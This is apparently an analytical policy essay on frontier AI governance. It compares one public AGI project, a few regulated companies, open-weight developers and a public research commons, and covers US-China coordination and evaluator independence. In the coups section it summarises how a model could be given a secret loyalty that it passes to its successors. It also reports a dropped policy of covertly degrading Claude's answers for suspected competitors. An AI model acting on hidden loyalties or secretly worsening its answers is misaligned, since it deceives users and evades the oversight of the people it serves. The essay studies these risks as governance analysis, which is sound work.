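In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the companies should design these rules at all. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Mowshowitz, gives him some support, stating that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

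Karpf compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. He argues that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are evaluating. If they earn as much as the staff, someone with a stake in the company will probably be paying them. Bank supervisors can do their work because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

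METR's published criticism of Anthropic counts against the idea that evaluators say only what companies want. It doesn't answer Karpf's point about power, since Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and can end it. But Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In September, Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and in November he argued that voluntary restraint isn't enough because a single careless developer could endanger the public. The two men now agree that the law should back the evaluators, but Karpf would give companies much less influence over what the law says.

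### China and the developers outside

Even a good American law would not cover Chinese developers, none of which signed the Accord. Their best models have trailed the American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If the American companies stopped completely, they would have roughly that long before losing their lead, and possibly longer because the followers would have less to copy. The lead would last longer if they only slowed down.

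In September, Amodei suggested several levels of international agreement. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. It would be harder to get governments to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

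The comparison with nuclear arms control is useful, but limits on AI would be harder to verify. Satellites can photograph both missile silos and data centres, but the images can't show whether a data centre's chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Each government would need inspectors or trustworthy monitoring equipment inside the other government's most valuable computing sites, which that government most wants to protect from spies.

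Amodei would combine talks with tight controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and action against distillation. He argues that a secure American lead would allow time to develop safeguards. Chinese officials may reasonably suspect that he wants to keep their country behind, and a country has little reason to sign an agreement that it expects to make its disadvantage permanent. In the race models, too, a team that knows it is behind may gain nothing if both sides promise to be cautious. However, China would also suffer if an AI system escaped control, and its non-binding safety framework already recommends testing for that danger.

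The American and Chinese governments have made a modest start. After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Another exchange is due by November. The incident channel could be valuable even if the governments never agree on a limit. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers during a test, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials could quickly explain that it wasn't a military attack.

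Any stricter agreement must cover open-weight models, since a limit would achieve little if a developer anywhere could publish a model beyond it. OpenAI said in September that international standards should cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Accepting this would be a much larger concession for Chinese companies that compete by giving their models away than for OpenAI, which sells access to its best models.

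An earlier plan from the AI Futures Project put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be better to regulate domestically first. American rules alone would reduce the country's lead. But they would also let the government test whether inspectors can verify a limit at companies it can compel to cooperate, before it asks China to accept the same inspections.

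## Would safety be better served by fewer developers or more?

With fewer developers, each would have less reason to rush, and there would be fewer models to steal. But whoever controlled the strongest systems would also face fewer rivals able to expose or resist them. The table compares four proposals, each of which would leave different risks in place.

| Proposal | Racing | Misuse by outsiders | Independent scrutiny | Abuse by those in control |
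|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public project | Mostly ends at home; may intensify with China | Fewer models to steal, but a bigger target | Weak unless the project's rules require it | Greatest danger |
| A few regulated companies | Continues unless rules limit speed | Companies can filter or withdraw models | Good if the regulator has access | Rivals provide a check; the regulator could have favourites |
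| Many developers, open weights | More rivals | Nobody can recall a model | Best for finished models | Harder to monopolise models, but not computers |
| A public research commons | Little direct effect | Depends on what it publishes | Better, including for training methods | More independent experts, but little power to resist |

### One public project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would run some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. "No startup can handle superintelligence", he wrote in *IV. The Project*. That year, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes the commission and suggests that the president may already have the necessary powers under the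 Defense Production Act, which lets the government force companies to accept contracts for national defence.

Others want public control because they distrust the companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a weapon of mass destruction can't be left to oligarchs. He objects to a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model only if it threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. He calls this permission to kill up to 50 people, but a threshold for blocking a release doesn't by itself make smaller harms legal.

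The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most detailed design, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites. The United States and eight allies would found the project, hire one or more existing companies to build the AI, and ban other frontier training in their territory. The United States would have 52% of the shares and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight.

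A government might ignore a vote it had lost, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Leaders of every founding country could switch off the project's data centres. Each country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to consent to decrypting them. He includes encryption only if it is technically feasible. That may be hard, because weights normally have to be decrypted while a model runs, and half the data centres would be on American soil.

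A single project would have no domestic rivals to race. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson think this advantage may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation might ease competition between separate companies without a merger. China might respond by combining its own developers. The project's leaders would also find it harder to pause if they had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

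MacAskill proposes building a lead large enough to allow for pauses. He wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and he accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. If a year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, then a project with three times the computing power would be six months ahead, and one with ten times would be just over a year ahead.

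The government couldn't easily get such a lead by outspending the companies. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American output, which Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* converts to about $122 billion today. Anthropic alone has $69.8 billion in purchase and lease commitments due within 12 months. A national project would have to take over the companies' computers as well as spend public money.

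A single project should be easier to secure, since it would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) ranks a national project as the most secure option, followed by an allied project and then private companies. But a single project would be a more attractive target, and foreign governments might attack it sooner. Public control wouldn't remove existing weaknesses. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation based on more than 100 interviews, found severe vulnerabilities in how the industry secures and manages frontier AI.

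Some prominent people who take the danger seriously still oppose the Manhattan Project model. Fortune (2025) reports that Google's former chief Eric Schmidt and two co-authors think it could backfire and prefer deterrence, transparency and international cooperation. Adam Thierer, who objects to government control altogether, writes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for it. That history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it can't show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

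Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure. Their conclusion depends partly on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. They put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many other people's estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept most of their reasoning and still want a single project, provided that it would slow down.

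### How control of AI could enable a coup

People who seize power illegally have usually needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the government running, and either group can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of both groups. The person seizing power could be a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company.

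"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could staff an army or a government with AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law. Someone inside a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve everyone but acts for one person at a critical moment. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A small group could also keep the strongest AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into its opponents' computers.

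Having several developers helps most against a group that keeps the strongest AI for itself, because others would have systems nearly as good. It also helps against secret loyalties, since experts at rival companies have the skill to find them and a reason to publish what they find. It helps less against AI systems that obey one leader, because a president could equip the whole army with one company's models even if five companies made equally good ones. Davidson et al. therefore also recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions.

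The main reply is that spreading powerful AI among more people makes it harder to stop any one of them from misusing it. Suppose each organisation with a sufficiently capable model has a 1% chance each year of using it to start a pandemic, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 3% with three such organisations and about 63% with 100. The others might be unable to prevent the harm. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

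These arguments concern different kinds of harm. A group planning a coup has to overpower everyone else, which is much harder if others have comparable AI, whereas a terrorist only has to succeed once. Spreading AI more widely therefore makes a coup harder and a biological attack easier, and the best number of developers depends partly on which danger is greater.

### A few regulated companies

Amodei would leave frontier AI with private companies but regulate them the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The government could block a model only if outside tests found an unacceptable risk of hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three.

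OpenAI accepts part of this argument in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which holds that representative government, not "private companies acting alone", should decide how society manages frontier risks. Both companies would be among the few licensed under such a system, so they have an interest in presenting a small, supervised industry as the natural arrangement.

A regulator can compare companies only if there are several. SecureBio's finding on GPT-5.6 Sol was embarrassing largely because the best rival models had refused far more of the same dangerous biological requests. If OpenAI had been the only developer, it could have argued that nobody could do better. Comparisons have limits, though, because companies that share methods may share blind spots.

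To end the race between developers, regulation would have to limit the speed of development as well as check safety, because a company that passes the required tests can still rush to start its next model. If a few companies sell access to closed models, they can limit misuse by monitoring customers and withdrawing a model that proves dangerous.

Amodei wants checks on abuse of power by both companies and governments, because he thinks AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either. He would also give anyone facing government action a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. This right would be easier to guarantee if several companies sold such systems than if the state ran the only one.

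Officials who can block models could also use that power against companies they dislike. A federal judge found that the government had done something similar to Anthropic when it designated the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei's proposal includes protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but their strength would depend on whether courts could enforce them quickly.

### Many developers and open-weight models

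When Mistral replied to the AI Safety Index in July 2026, it also made a case for having many developers. It told Axios that open, independently examined models are a check on the power of a few companies. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, extended the argument in Le Monde in October, where he called frontier models indispensable to science and criticised companies that keep their advantages to themselves, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

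Open weights make outside scrutiny easier, although researchers still can't see how a company trained its model unless the company also releases its data and methods. Users also gain some independence, because nobody can take a downloaded model away from them or change it without their knowledge.

Criminals gain the same independence, and the danger depends on how capable open models become. When the best open model is well behind the leaders, as it was on the Intelligence Index in October 2026, society has some time to prepare for what the next open model will be able to do. But the same delay weakens Mistral's argument about power, because a model many months behind is a poor check on the company with the newest one.

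Open weights spread access to models, but not the computing power to run them. A government with a million chips and a university with a hundred can download the same model, but the government can run vastly more copies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply-chain chokepoints, finds that three companies provide 63% of cloud computing. Using a broad definition of frontier models, it finds that the companies making them are much less concentrated, equivalent to a market of about 20 equal-sized companies. A market can therefore have many model developers that all depend on the same few suppliers.

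Founding more companies wouldn't necessarily add competitors at the frontier either. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that researchers founded 29 new AI labs in two years and raised $23 billion. That is an average of less than $0.8 billion per lab, while Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on research computing in six months. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that business ties in the industry became more concentrated between December 2022 and June 2026 even as the number of companies grew. It counted ties, not sales, and suggests that measuring revenue would probably show even higher concentration.

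The open approach has mixed effects on racing. More capable rivals usually make a race closer, as in the game-theoretic models, and each open model gives followers a cheaper start. But free alternatives could also reduce the reward for being first, because customers won't pay much for a small advantage. This reduction would matter less to a company that expects its lead to become permanent.

### A publicly funded research commons

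In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons but rejects the idea that a few companies should therefore control it. He wants public and philanthropic money to support a large shared research effort that would give researchers from many institutions frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models and support staff. He admits that this effort couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push it towards methods the companies overlook.

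Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision. The case is minor compared with a coup, but it shows how a company can use its control of a model against people who depend on it, and how hard this would be for outsiders to notice.

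His analogy is the early internet, whose designers published its basic rules so that anyone could build on them. The comparison works well for shared knowledge but less well for cost. A programmer could write an early website on an ordinary computer, but experiments on how large AI models learn need far more computing power.

A commons could do that kind of work without trying to build the world's best model. Its researchers could test whether a safety method works on several companies' models, study how misconduct develops during training, and publish failures that a company would prefer to keep quiet. A tenth of Anthropic's research computing would cost about $1.2 billion a year, which is a lot for a university but modest for a large government. It is roughly a hundredth of a Manhattan-scale programme.

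Such a body would still need the companies' permission to study their newest models, unless a law required access. It wouldn't directly slow the race, and the discoveries it published could speed up developers everywhere. If it released the weights of a powerful model, it would create the same risk of misuse as any other developer that did so, so it might have to share dangerous models only with approved researchers. It could warn the public about a developer that was abusing its power, but it couldn't do much to resist that developer without a comparable AI system.

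Public research bodies have begun to work with AI companies. In October, CERN, the European physics laboratory, agreed to develop a model with Mistral and train it on particle collisions. The partners gave no budget or timetable. The project shows that a public laboratory can work with a developer on a specialised model, but that is a much smaller task than studying the most capable general-purpose models.

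### What can change while the number stays the same

Hadshar and Davidson think the choice between one project and several matters less than the difference between good and bad versions of each. An industry of three companies could be fairly safe or very dangerous, depending on how far ahead the leader is and what the others can do about it.

The leader's margin could matter more as AI takes over AI research. In a joint paper, researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned that a small lead could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or state. They estimate, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand now working on frontier models. They also name obstacles that could prevent this, including limited hardware and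 diminishing returns from research.

A law could limit the leader's margin without changing the number of companies. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power also counts improvements in method. If it grows ninefold a year, a tenfold gap takes about a year to build up, so their rule would allow a lead of that length. Limiting the lead to three months would mean sharing models trained with about 60% as much effective computing power as the best, which is close to handing over the newest product. More copies of the weights would also give thieves more chances to steal them.

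Common rules can also change without a change in the number of developers. On 9 November 2026, several governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, backed the Paris Call. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the shared aim as AI that is secure and "widely available to all". According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to interrupt their models. A public directory would list non-sensitive test results. Closed and open developers signed the same text, which suggests that some rules can suit both, but the announcement set no timetable or penalties.

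Governments could also give outsiders more access. Hinton and his co-authors propose auditors inside the companies and compulsory reports on how much research AI does, how fast models are improving and how companies divide their research spending. Separately, a government could give a regulator the power to withdraw a company's computing capacity, much as SpaceX could withdraw a large part of Anthropic's within months.

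### Three equals or one clear leader?

Suppose two industries have three companies each. The best company is one month ahead of the other two in the close industry and a year ahead in the lopsided one. In each industry, the leader wants to spend three months checking its newest model before using it to build the next.

In the close industry, a leader that stops alone for the check ends up two months behind, so it and its rivals will be tempted to shorten the check. In the lopsided industry, the leader is still nine months ahead when it finishes, so it can be careful without losing its lead, although nothing forces it to be.

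The comparison reverses when the danger is abuse of power. If the leader of the close industry automates its research, its rivals should be able to do the same about a month later. In the lopsided industry, the leader would have automated research to itself for about a year. If automation doubled its speed, it would make two years' progress in that time. Rivals and regulators would then be trying to check its systems with much weaker ones.

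Which industry is safer depends on how far people can trust the leader, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the race in the close industry carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. A responsible leader in the lopsided industry would reduce this to 5%, but one that abused its position would raise the chance of a comparable disaster to 50%. If *q* is the probability of abuse, the lopsided industry is safer when

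5% × (1 − *q*) + 50% × *q* < 20%,

or when *q* is below one in three. Now suppose the law requires all three companies in the close industry to wait three months, so that waiting costs none of them its place. If that reduces the danger there to 8%, the lopsided industry is safer only when *q* is below about 7%.

The case for a single leader is therefore strongest when nobody can enforce common rules. If a government can enforce them, three close rivals can be careful without falling behind, and can still keep watch on one another. If one company is far ahead, a regulator could also put auditors inside it, which should make abuse less likely. But forcing that company to share its newest models would remove much of the lead that let it take its time.
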